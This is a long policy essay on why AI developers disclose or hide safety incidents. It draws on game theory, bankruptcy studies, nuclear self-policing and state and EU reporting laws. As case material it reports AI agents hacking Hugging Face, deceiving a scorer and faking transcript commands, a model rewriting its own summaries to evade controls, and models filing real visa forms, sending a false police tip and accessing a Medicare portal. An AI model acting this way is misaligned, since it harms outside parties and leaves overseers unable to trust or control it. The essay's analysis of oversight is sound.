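Some employees also had money at stake. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, describes an investigation that collected evidence of restrictive non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI and threats to employees' vested equity (company shares they had already earned). A doctor in an authoritarian state may risk prison for speaking out, which is far worse. But a hospital has many doctors, and patients' relatives can talk too, whereas perhaps a few dozen people at a developer understand a particular incident, so the company can easily guess which of them spoke to a reporter.

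OpenAI's new framework lets employees ask for disclosure without going to the press, which is safer for them. This is an improvement for someone who thinks a problem has been overlooked. It helps less if senior staff know about the problem and have decided not to publish it, because the request goes to them.

### Logs for later readers

Retained logs would let outsiders discover later what they could not see at the time. For example, DseWiki kept its edit history, so the researchers could read posts that a moderator had deleted months before. In 2026, Anthropic could likewise find old incidents because it had kept its transcripts.

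Companies do not always keep all their records. When OpenAI rebuilt the software repository that its agents had overloaded in July, it wiped their message board as a side effect, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's restructuring. Enough transcripts survived for investigators to reconstruct much of what happened. A rule requiring developers to copy such material before repairing a system would be inexpensive and would make it easy to tell accidental loss from deliberate deletion.

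Logs may also become less informative. OpenAI tested Astra, the model it began to release in September, and found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. Investigators would still have a record of what an agent did but would know less about why.

Knowing that someone may read the logs one day could discourage a developer from hiding an incident, but that person may read them much too late to help. In Sverdlovsk, two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes from the Soviet security service after the anthrax deaths of 1979. The samples helped prove that the victims had inhaled the spores, but the paper showing this was not published until 1993. An outsider could read a developer's logs much sooner, but only if the developer handed over copies while the tests were still running.

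## What rivals gain when a developer discloses

Competing developers are outsiders too, and they have more at stake than a volunteer searching old wikis. When an AI developer admits that its agents broke into someone else's servers, its customers may move to a rival (the competitive effect), or they may decide that all such agents are unsafe and buy fewer from every developer (the contagion effect).

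A developer may stay silent for fear of helping its rivals, and a government can have a similar reason. Countries compete for export markets, and exporters elsewhere can profit when a country admits to an animal disease. The reporting game doesn't include a country's competitors, which makes this motive look unique to developers.

### Thai chicken and Brazilian chicken

In January 2004 Thailand, then one of the world's largest chicken exporters, admitted that it had avian influenza. The European Union and Japan stopped buying its raw chicken. Thai exports fell from a little under 500,000 tonnes in 2003 to about 200,000 in 2004, while Brazil's rose from about 1.9 million tonnes to 2.4 million, according to the US Department of Agriculture.

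The Thai ban accounts for only part of Brazil's gain. Brazilian exports had already grown by about 300,000 tonnes the year before, and some countries restricted American chicken in early 2004 because the United States had outbreaks of its own. Still, many buyers who could not get Thai chicken turned to Brazil.

The chicken trade also shows the contagion effect. When the virus reached Europe in the winter of 2005–2006, many people there stopped eating chicken, and Brazil's exports fell in 2006 even though the country had no outbreak.

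So rivals do gain when a country discloses an outbreak, and the difference from AI is smaller than it first appears. The remaining difference is in what a rival can do with its gain. Brazil sold more chicken, but this did not make Thailand's recovery much harder. Thai producers turned to cooked chicken, which importers accepted because heat kills the virus, and the EU lifted its ban on raw Thai chicken in 2012.

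AI developers, by contrast, think a lead may grow by itself, because a good model can help build the next one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not automate its research this way. A developer that stops work to investigate an incident might then fall behind permanently. The belief that a lead grows by itself may be wrong, but a developer that holds it will still see a rival's gain as a disadvantage of disclosure.

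### What bankruptcies do to competitors

The best evidence on which effect is stronger comes from bankruptcies. Researchers use event studies, which compare how a share price moved on the day of some news with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market. If a competitor's shares fall 3% on a day when they would normally have fallen 2%, researchers attribute the remaining 1% to the news.

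*Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) found that competitors lost 1% of their value on average when a firm announced its bankruptcy. The loss was larger in industries with a lot of debt and in those where the bankrupt firm's shares had tended to move with its competitors'. But in highly concentrated industries with little debt, competitors gained.

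Later work suggests that market structure also matters. Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that surviving airlines gained value when another airline went bankrupt, whereas surviving railroads lost value when another railroad did. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* finds that companies pay more interest on new loans around the time a rival files for bankruptcy. The increase is smaller in concentrated industries and especially large in the middle of a wave of bankruptcies.

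The AI industry is concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A customer who leaves one has few alternatives, which should help the other two. But developers train similar models by similar methods, so an incident at one company is also evidence about the others. In that respect, the AI industry resembles those in which competitors lost most.

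Debt is harder to judge. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It had also agreed to pay around $450 billion for computing power over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of these contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. As with a loan, a company has to make such payments even if its customers leave, so an industry-wide drop in demand could do it a lot of harm.

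Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning is weak evidence that this would happen, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this prospectus has 93 pages of them.

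AI rivals also own shares in and supply each other, which reduces what they gain from each other's trouble. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares around its listing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic has promised Google $111 billion for computing power. It may also pay SpaceX, another competitor, up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If customers left Anthropic for Google's models, Google would gain sales, but its Anthropic shares would lose some of their value.

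Bankruptcy is also an imperfect comparison, because a bankrupt airline may stop flying, which forces its passengers to choose another. A developer that reports an incident usually keeps selling its model, so its rivals should gain less than a bankrupt airline's rivals do.

### When silence counts as bad news

Staying silent may not protect a developer from its rivals, because customers can draw conclusions from the silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call it unravelling.

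Suppose customers would value each developer's safety record at between 0 and 100 if they could see it, with all values equally likely. A developer can open its records to prove their value, but it cannot fake them. If every developer stays silent, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 opens its records. Customers then know that the silent ones are below 50 and assume 25, so every developer above 25 opens its records too. This continues until only the worst developers have nothing to gain from disclosing, and customers treat silence as proof of the worst possible record.

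Companies do keep secrets, so the argument must fail somewhere. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that companies can gain by staying silent when disclosure is costly. Suppose opening its records costs a developer 10, because rivals and plaintiffs will read them. A developer with a record worth 20 then gets 10 by disclosing. It also gets 10 by staying silent if customers assume that silent developers' records are spread evenly between 0 and 20 and value them at the average. Developers with records worth less than 20 therefore stay silent.

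In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out another gap, which is that outsiders may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose 25 of 100 developers have never examined their records and the other 75 have. If the developers that know they are worth less than 33 stay silent, there are about 25 of them, worth 17 on average. The 25 that never looked are worth 50 on average. Customers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent developer at about 33, including one that knows it is worth 15.

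This opportunity to hide shrinks slowly as more of the 100 look. Even if only 4 had never looked, the worst sixth of the other 96 would still do better by staying silent.

An AI developer that reports an incident may help its competitors, and outsiders rarely know whether a silent developer has had an incident, has looked for one, or has kept the records it would need to find one. Anthropic published a search of its transcripts, which showed that it had looked. This also made the silence of developers that have not published such a search a little more suspicious.

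Asking every developer the same questions would have a similar effect. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a company that tests and secures AI systems, suggested some to NPR, including whether a developer's agents had ever illicitly accessed external services or tried to undermine their own safety training. A developer that publicly refused to answer yes or no would no longer look like one with nothing to report.

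Unravelling also depends on developers being able to prove that their answers are true, because a "no" that nobody checks is little more informative than silence. Meinke complained that the public relies on developers to investigate thoroughly and report honestly, and that they were doing neither, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

### When disclosure is worth it

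An example with invented units shows how much the competitive and contagion effects might matter. Suppose a developer finds an incident that nobody else knows about. If the news gets out, the developer loses 10 in sales and legal costs, plus 3 as its share of the damage to the whole industry. If it reports the incident itself, it gets help worth 2 from outside experts. If it stays silent and someone exposes the incident, it loses another 20 in fines and trust.

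| | It discloses | It stays silent and nobody finds out | It stays silent and someone exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own loss | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Its share of the industry's loss | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Help from others | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for silence | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total cost** | **11** | **0** | **33** |

If *q* is the chance of exposure, the expected loss from silence is 33*q*. The loss from disclosure is 11, so disclosure is the better choice when *q* is above 1/3.

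Suppose the news also lets a rival get ahead in the race for better models, and the developer loses another 5 as a result. Its loss from disclosure rises to 16 and its loss from exposure to 38, so it discloses only if the chance of exposure is above 16/38, or 0.42. The rise in the threshold is limited because the rival gains from the news whoever reports it.

Raising the penalty from 20 to 30 would offset the rival's gain and return the threshold to 1/3. Raising the value of help from 2 to about 5.3 would do the same, and a developer would surely prefer more help to a larger penalty.

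The severity of an incident discourages disclosure more than the race does. Even without a race, a developer whose own loss was 40 would disclose only if the chance of exposure were above 0.65. A fixed penalty is therefore least effective at getting developers to disclose the most severe incidents.

Timing could matter as much. In the example, a loss next year counts as heavily as one today. A developer that gave the later loss half as much weight, perhaps because it was about to sell shares, would disclose the original incident only if the chance were above 2/3.

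### Whether rivals look for each other's incidents

The competitive effect makes disclosure less attractive, but it also raises the chance of exposure, because a rival that would gain 5 from a developer's bad news has a reason to look for it.

Suppose the chance of exposure is 0.35 when nobody is searching. Without a race, the developer would disclose, because 0.35 is above the threshold of 1/3. If the race raised the threshold to 0.42 and the chance stayed the same, the developer would stay silent. But if rivals also start to search and the chance rises to 0.45, the developer discloses. With these thresholds, the race leads to more silence only if it raises the chance of exposure by less than about 0.09, the amount by which it raises the threshold.

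Rivals would be good at tracing another developer's agents. They know what traces their own agents leave, and they have people who can read thousands of odd messages and tell which come from a machine. Yet it was mostly independent researchers who traced OpenAI's agents across public wikis in 2026, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that a competitor helped them or found such an incident first.

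The contagion effect may explain this. Suppose a rival would gain 5 in new business by exposing an incident but lose 3 when customers and regulators turn against the whole industry. Its net gain is only 2, minus whatever it spends looking for evidence. If it would lose 6 instead of 3, it is better off keeping quiet, even if it comes across the evidence by accident.

Rivals may also fear an answer in kind. Anthropic could hardly have publicised a break-in by OpenAI's agents without someone asking about its own.

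### The order of the disclosures in 2026

OpenAI told the public on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reported its first three incidents on 30 July, and Meta also said within weeks that its models had hacked real systems. Google confirmed an incident only after press reports.

OpenAI had little to gain from silence by then, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating. When exposure is close to certain, the developer in the example discloses almost however much disclosure would hurt it. OpenAI's announcement is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done with a secret it could keep.

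Anthropic had more choice about disclosing, because it found its incidents by searching its own records. But OpenAI had already suffered much of the damage. Customers and regulators already knew that AI agents could break out of tests, so the industry's loss had largely happened, and a second company with milder incidents could expect less attention. If this reduced Anthropic's own loss in the example from 10 to 6 and its share of the industry's loss to nothing, disclosure would be worthwhile if the chance of exposure were above only 0.15 (4/26). Trading partners' suspicions have the same effect in the signalling game.

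On this reading, the first developer to disclose suffers the most, and every developer would rather be second. A simpler explanation for the order is that OpenAI's news gave the others a reason to search, and they reported what they found. Both explanations may be true, and a handful of companies is too few to distinguish between them.

The order therefore leaves open whether any developer would disclose first if it thought nobody would find out. OpenAI's handling of DseWiki is closer to such a case. The chance of exposure must have looked small for most of the summer, so the example would predict OpenAI's silence until Reuters wrote about the site. OpenAI's explanation, that it saw misalignment as a research matter, would also predict that silence.

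### What happened to sales and share prices

The few available figures suggest that customers did not punish OpenAI for having the worst incident, and that it did not lose ground to Anthropic after July. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and its growth had sped up after it launched its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI declined to comment. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which relays the report, adds that OpenAI had cut the prices of its cheaper models.

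Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. This was 45% more than in the previous quarter, growth that thezvi considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He thinks users disliked several of its models and were impressed by Astra.

Customers therefore seem to have cared more about which model was better than about whose agents had hacked a company. But nobody knows what OpenAI would have earned without the attack. If the attack had driven away a tenth of its new customers, the loss would not be noticeable in figures that grow this fast.

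The effect on investors is less clear. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that both companies had filed to list their shares by June. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed his company's listing until at least 2027. "Given everything happening with safety", he told Fortune, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman backs call to slow AI, delays company's IPO* (2026). By then, more than 15 US states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

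The delay in listing is the clearest sign that the incident may have set OpenAI back relative to a rival, though companies delay listings for many reasons. Altman also said OpenAI felt no pressure to list, and the company has since been raising money privately.

Anthropic went ahead with its public offering after its disclosures of July and October. It filed its public prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The prospectus mentions the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was selling its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had aimed for. The shares closed at $97.17 the next day, according to WGCU.

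In early October some investors thought Anthropic could be worth $2 trillion, but by November they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. The false police tip and the visa applications became public in the same weeks, but The Paypers connects the lower estimates with a company briefing on its finances and a sharp fall in technology shares.

A record share sale shows that a developer can report several embarrassing incidents in the four months before it lists and still find eager buyers, though investors might have paid more if its record had been clean. Openness may even have helped Anthropic, because it markets itself to businesses as the company that takes safety seriously. The loss of 10 in the example could therefore be close to zero for Anthropic and much larger for a company with a different image.

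Large customers could also change a developer's incentive to disclose. Two companies, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). That would be about $3.3 billion for the first half of the year. The reporting game assumed that buyers were too scattered to do anything but stop buying. A customer of this size can demand to hear about incidents as a condition of its contract, and a developer may prefer to tell it privately. The customer would then be safer, but a wiki owner or a competing developer would not hear about the incident.

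Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, so researchers can test the two effects on them directly. If the shares rise relative to the market after OpenAI reports another serious incident, investors expect the competitive effect to outweigh contagion. If they fall, investors expect contagion to be stronger. This test was impossible in July, when neither company was publicly traded.

### How nuclear operators policed one another

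The American nuclear industry shows what can happen when the contagion effect is strong and the competitive effect is almost absent. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency water supply.

In September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor there was running at low power, and the operators recognised the problem after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that made both reactors saw that the mistake could be serious elsewhere and wrote a memo proposing new instructions. The instructions did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident, so the early warning was wasted without anyone having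 to hide anything from the public.

Joseph Rees described the industry's response in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Electricity company executives realised that the public and the regulator would not distinguish careful operators from careless ones, and that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. It also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and shares the lessons.

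INPO could not fine anyone, so it relied largely on embarrassment. It graded the plants, and at a yearly meeting the chief executives all heard how each of them had done. The industry's own insurance company also charged badly rated plants more. In 1987, the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators were found asleep. INPO told the owner's board that its management was failing, and the company's top executives soon left.

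AI developers have some of the same reasons to want their competitors to be careful that nuclear companies had after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Anthropic has warned that an incident at any AI company could harm all of them.

But the nuclear companies were mostly regional monopolies. A utility in Ohio did not win customers in Pennsylvania by being safer, so it could lend its best engineers to a troubled plant without losing business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, hire from the same small group of researchers and hope to build the next important model first. If Anthropic's engineers inspected OpenAI's training runs, they would help protect both companies from a scandal, but they would also see how OpenAI trains its models.

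Operators were frank with INPO partly because it kept its plant evaluations from the public. Contagion makes firms want fewer accidents in their industry, but it also makes them want less bad news about it. An AI version of INPO could easily become a place where developers disclosed incidents only to each other. That would still be better than telling no one, since other developers could check their own models.

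Some proposals would deliberately give developers a financial stake in each other's safety. Trout and colleagues, who include insurers as well as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, suggest that developers might form a mutual insurance company to cover extreme losses. Each member of a mutual pays for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to ask how the others run their tests and to want careless members charged more. The insurers in Trout's group would profit from such a market, but members of the mutual would still have this incentive.

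An agreement to slow down would address the race directly. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for limits on the pace of AI progress across the industry, and Altman agreed they were needed. If such limits held, a developer that paused to investigate an incident would lose less ground, and the extra loss of 5 in the example would shrink. Without them, each company can say it would stop if the others did. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus this way, except for its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

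### Lessons and trade secrets in the same report

A rival may gain from an incident report by learning from it, even if it wins no customers. Much of this learning is welcome. For example, a developer that reads how OpenAI's agents left notes for each other in a software repository can immediately search its own repositories for similar notes.

The same report can also show a competitor what agents can do. If it describes how hundreds of agents divided up work and shared what they found, readers could use it to catch such behaviour or to build agents that cooperate better on paid tasks. A developer may be worried enough about helping competitors build better agents that it publishes only a vague account, which also makes the behaviour harder for others to catch.

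In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) try to separate the two kinds of information. Under their proposal, developers would tell each other, independent experts and the government about incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities, but would tell only the government about their training methods and upcoming models. Kolt and colleagues admit the line is hard to draw, since an advanced technique for controlling a model is both a safety measure and part of what makes the model useful.

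Their other idea is reciprocity, where only developers that contribute reports may read those of others. In the example, this would make the help a disclosing developer receives more valuable and stop competitors from learning from its reports without contributing their own.

WHO's member states have already tried something similar with influenza. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of its avian influenza virus to WHO because foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that it feared it could not afford. Indonesia objected to others making money from what it shared, but it did not want to hide the outbreak. The dispute ended with a 2011 agreement under which countries share samples and the companies that use them contribute vaccines, drugs or money in return.

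That bargain covers a sample anyone can test, from patients whose illness the government has already acknowledged. Reciprocity among AI developers would be easier to abuse, because a developer could qualify by disclosing a few trivial incidents while withholding the important one, and the others would have no sample to check. The rule would also exclude a developer that never searched its own records, since it would have nothing to contribute, even though it might need the others' warnings most.

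## Whether a government can compel a company where no one can compel a state

Developers that trade reports with each other can always hold back the important one, but a government can order a company to report, send inspectors and fine it for staying silent. WHO can do none of this to a state that hides an outbreak. The comparison with outbreaks depends on nobody being able to force disclosure, which is false in principle for AI developers. In practice, the American laws written for this purpose mostly require a report only after someone has suffered serious harm, when the chance to act early may already have passed.

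### What a state owes WHO

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries. WHO's members adopted the current version in 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event on its territory that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern. An event qualifies if officials judge that it meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it is likely to spread abroad, and it is likely to bring restrictions on travel or trade. States must always report a few diseases, including SARS and any new subtype of human influenza.

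The duty can apply early under these questions, because a cluster of strange pneumonias can be serious and unexpected before anyone knows the cause or how far it will spread.

A state that ignores the duty pays no fine, but the regulations did give WHO one new power, to warn its members about an outbreak without the affected country's agreement. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes how WHO's lack of this power before the reform affected its response to SARS. On 27 November 2002 the Canadian news-scanning system alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. WHO asked the Chinese government about it, and the government dismissed the request. WHO did not ask formally again until 10 February 2003, 75 days after the first alert.

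WHO still has to ask the state first. But if the state refuses to cooperate, WHO may now tell other countries what it has learned from unofficial sources, provided the risk is large enough to justify it.

### What the power to publish changes

Ge models this power as a game between a state with an outbreak, WHO, and the powerful countries that respond. The state and WHO both know how severe the outbreak is. The state decides whether to report it, and WHO decides whether to publish. The powerful countries then choose how much help to send and how far to close their borders.

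Their response depends on *α*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the state is tied to them. If they are certain that the outbreak is severe, their help *m* and their bans *b* are

*m* = (1 + *α*) / *γ*  and  *b* = (1 − *α*) / *λ*

where *γ* and *λ* reflect how expensive help and bans are for them. Closer ties bring more help and fewer bans, because cutting off a close partner also hurts the countries that do it.

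Suppose a severe outbreak does a state 100 units of damage if it gets no help and faces no bans. With *γ* = 4 and *λ* = 2, if a state with close ties (*α* = 0.6) reports the outbreak, help would prevent 40 units of damage and bans would add 20. Its loss would fall to 80, so it reports without any pressure. For a more isolated state (*α* = 0.1), help would prevent 27.5 units and bans would add 45. Reporting would raise its loss to 117.5, so it stays silent.

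If the isolated state expects WHO to publish anyway, it can no longer avoid the bans by staying silent. Hiding the outbreak would also do some damage to its reputation, so it may as well report.

Ge tested the prediction on WHO's published outbreak news for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, using United Nations votes to measure how isolated each country was from the United States. After the reform, the number of reports rose more for isolated countries than for others. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the estimate is three to four times larger when the analysis allows each country its own trend over time. The count might also have risen because WHO was publishing more on its own, but the result held when Ge removed the reports that gave no sign of the government's cooperation.

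In the model, WHO can detect the outbreak without the state's help. A similar body for AI would often have nothing to publish, because much of what goes wrong at a developer never leaves its servers. To learn about it, an authority needs the power to demand the company's records.

### Four kinds of reportable incident

California's law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

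| What happens | Harm needed before the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
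| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it must not happen in a test designed to provoke it |

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only deception could have made it reportable. Arnold and Llerena, writing soon after OpenAI's announcement, thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI. They also thought the company was probably not exempt, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was the increased risk of catastrophe, because the attack did limited financial damage.

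METR and Redwood Research later strengthened the case for deception by finding that the agents had aimed to fool a scorer and had faked some commands in their transcripts. Even so, according to GovAI, California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

The deception category is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it is the hardest to recognise. A developer must decide whether its model was deceiving it or merely using every available means to finish a task, and then how much the behaviour raises the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may be unable to answer these questions without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. A health ministry, by contrast, can notify WHO of an illness it doesn't understand, and its lack of understanding is one reason to do so.

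The same problem affects the case OpenAI disclosed in September, in which a model rewrote its own working summaries. This looks like an attempt to get around the developer's controls, but honest lawyers could disagree about whether the 27 edited summaries show a materially increased risk of catastrophe or only a bug.

### Deadlines in Brussels and Albany

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. Under the accompanying code of practice, they have 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

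A serious incident under the act must also lead to harm, but the act counts more kinds of harm than California's law does, including serious damage to property. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, which California's law apparently did not require it to report. GovAI criticizes the European rules for not requiring an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

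New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, a developer will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

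These deadlines would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had been required to report the message board that its staff noticed around 26 May, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 29 May, 43 days before the attack began, and California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 10 June, a month before it. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three therefore adds little as long as the definition leaves out the message board.

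New York will also require large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Under current guidance, these are due within 30 days after the end of each quarter. If the rule had applied in 2026, OpenAI's summary for April to June would have been due by 30 July, 17 days after the attack ended.

No reporting deadline covers the time before a developer notices an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and another nine to tell them. A 72-hour rule that covered such tips would have required Anthropic to tell the police six days sooner.

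### Fines and confidentiality

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. In the earlier example, a developer that hid an incident lost an extra 20 if someone exposed it, so it disclosed if it thought the chance of exposure was above 1/3. Without that extra loss, it would disclose only if it thought the chance was above 11/13, or about 0.85. A fine that is small next to the company's other losses barely lowers that threshold.

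European fines are more of a threat. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion.

A legal duty may still change behaviour when the fine is small. OpenAI said it had treated misalignment as a research question, which researchers could write up whenever they had enough material. A legal deadline forces someone in the company to decide whether to report and to record the reason. It also gives employees clearer grounds to complain. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws, and her office has encouraged people who work in the industry to come forward, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

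Confidentiality can also reduce the harm a company risks by reporting. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a rival or a plaintiff cannot get them that way. New York's law lets a large developer make some redactions in the safety framework it must publish, but the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

But a report that stays in a state office does not warn the owner of a wiki full of agents' messages. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict what the state may share from developers' assessments of their internal models. If such an assessment revealed a threat to national security, the federal government would be better able to handle it than an agency in Illinois.

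### The voluntary federal rules

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published the federal guidance that defines control incidents and near misses, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). The guidance suits an early reporting window much better than the state laws do, because it covers incidents that haven't affected an outsider. Under its definition, OpenAI would have had something to report in late May.

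But the guidance is voluntary, so a developer breaks no law merely by ignoring it. In it, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to contact affected parties, share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Turning this definition into a legal duty would be difficult. If a developer's agents took unapproved actions as often as those in the British government's tests, 10,000 runs a day would produce about 800 reports daily, most of them trivial. An agency would need a way to score severity to find the important ones, and the three agencies left that to future work.

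A broader duty could also discourage developers from looking for incidents, much as sanctions discourage surveillance in the reporting game. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a minimum standard of risk assessment, so that a developer cannot avoid reporting by not checking. GovAI proposes trialling safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for candid early reports.

Governments announced several changes in November, but none had made the broader definition compulsory by early December. On 18 November California's governor published recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Bills in Congress would make incident reporting mandatory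 nationwide, but they had not become law as of late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

A White House task force that President Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy discussed national reporting standards on 12 November. It also urged agencies to be more lenient with companies over cyber incidents, though accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies when an AI attack has overwhelmed their defences.

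Relief for victims would make a bank or hospital more willing to report that an agent had broken in, which raises the chance that a silent developer is exposed. Relief for developers would instead reduce what they lose by disclosing an incident. If this relief cut the developer's own loss in the example from 10 to 6, and the extra loss for hiding an incident stayed at 20, the developer would disclose when the chance of exposure was above 0.24 (7/29). The developer would also have less reason to prevent incidents.

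### Twenty visa forms and a Medicare portal

Anthropic's visa applications show how a developer behaves when it seems to have no clear duty to report. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, but the copy did not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. All 20 applications were made between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, which cites The New York Times. Hoefer also gives May and August, so PJ Media's date of August 2025 for most of them is probably a mistake.

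A false visa form injures nobody, so it falls outside the categories in the state laws unless the model was also deceiving Anthropic in a dangerous way. There is no published evidence that it was. The federal guidance would probably count the form as a control incident, but the agencies published that guidance eight days after Anthropic contacted the State Department. Anthropic therefore seems to have reported the forms voluntarily.

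The White House task force responded the next day that immediate disclosure was "not optional". UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the task force did not explain how it would monitor companies or what would happen to one that stayed silent. A week later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa forms as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. The task force has until the beginning of February, 120 days from 4 October, to make its recommendations.

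Awkwardly, a company's own report became the example of why companies must be compelled to disclose incidents. A developer that saw this might not disclose its next minor one. But a general duty to report would help a developer that wants to be honest, because a report attracts less attention when every competitor has to file one.

Anthropic has other reasons to be wary of the government it reports to. The company warns in its share prospectus that government bodies could single it out for its public statements on AI safety and regulation, for example with investigations or visa actions against its staff, according to Rahman in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Even if this warning is mostly a legal precaution, a company that fears its regulator will probably tell it no more than the law requires.

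A foreign government has less power to make a developer disclose an incident. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about access to an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia can threaten OpenAI's business there, but it first has to know there is something to ask about. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and holds the records of what its agents do. A report under California's law would go to a Californian office, which has no duty to pass it on to Australia.

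These two cases involve different companies and different incidents, so they cannot show that developers treat foreign governments worse than their own. They do show a gap in the state laws, which send reports to the developer's regulator but do not require it to tell the victim.

### When the government wants its companies to win

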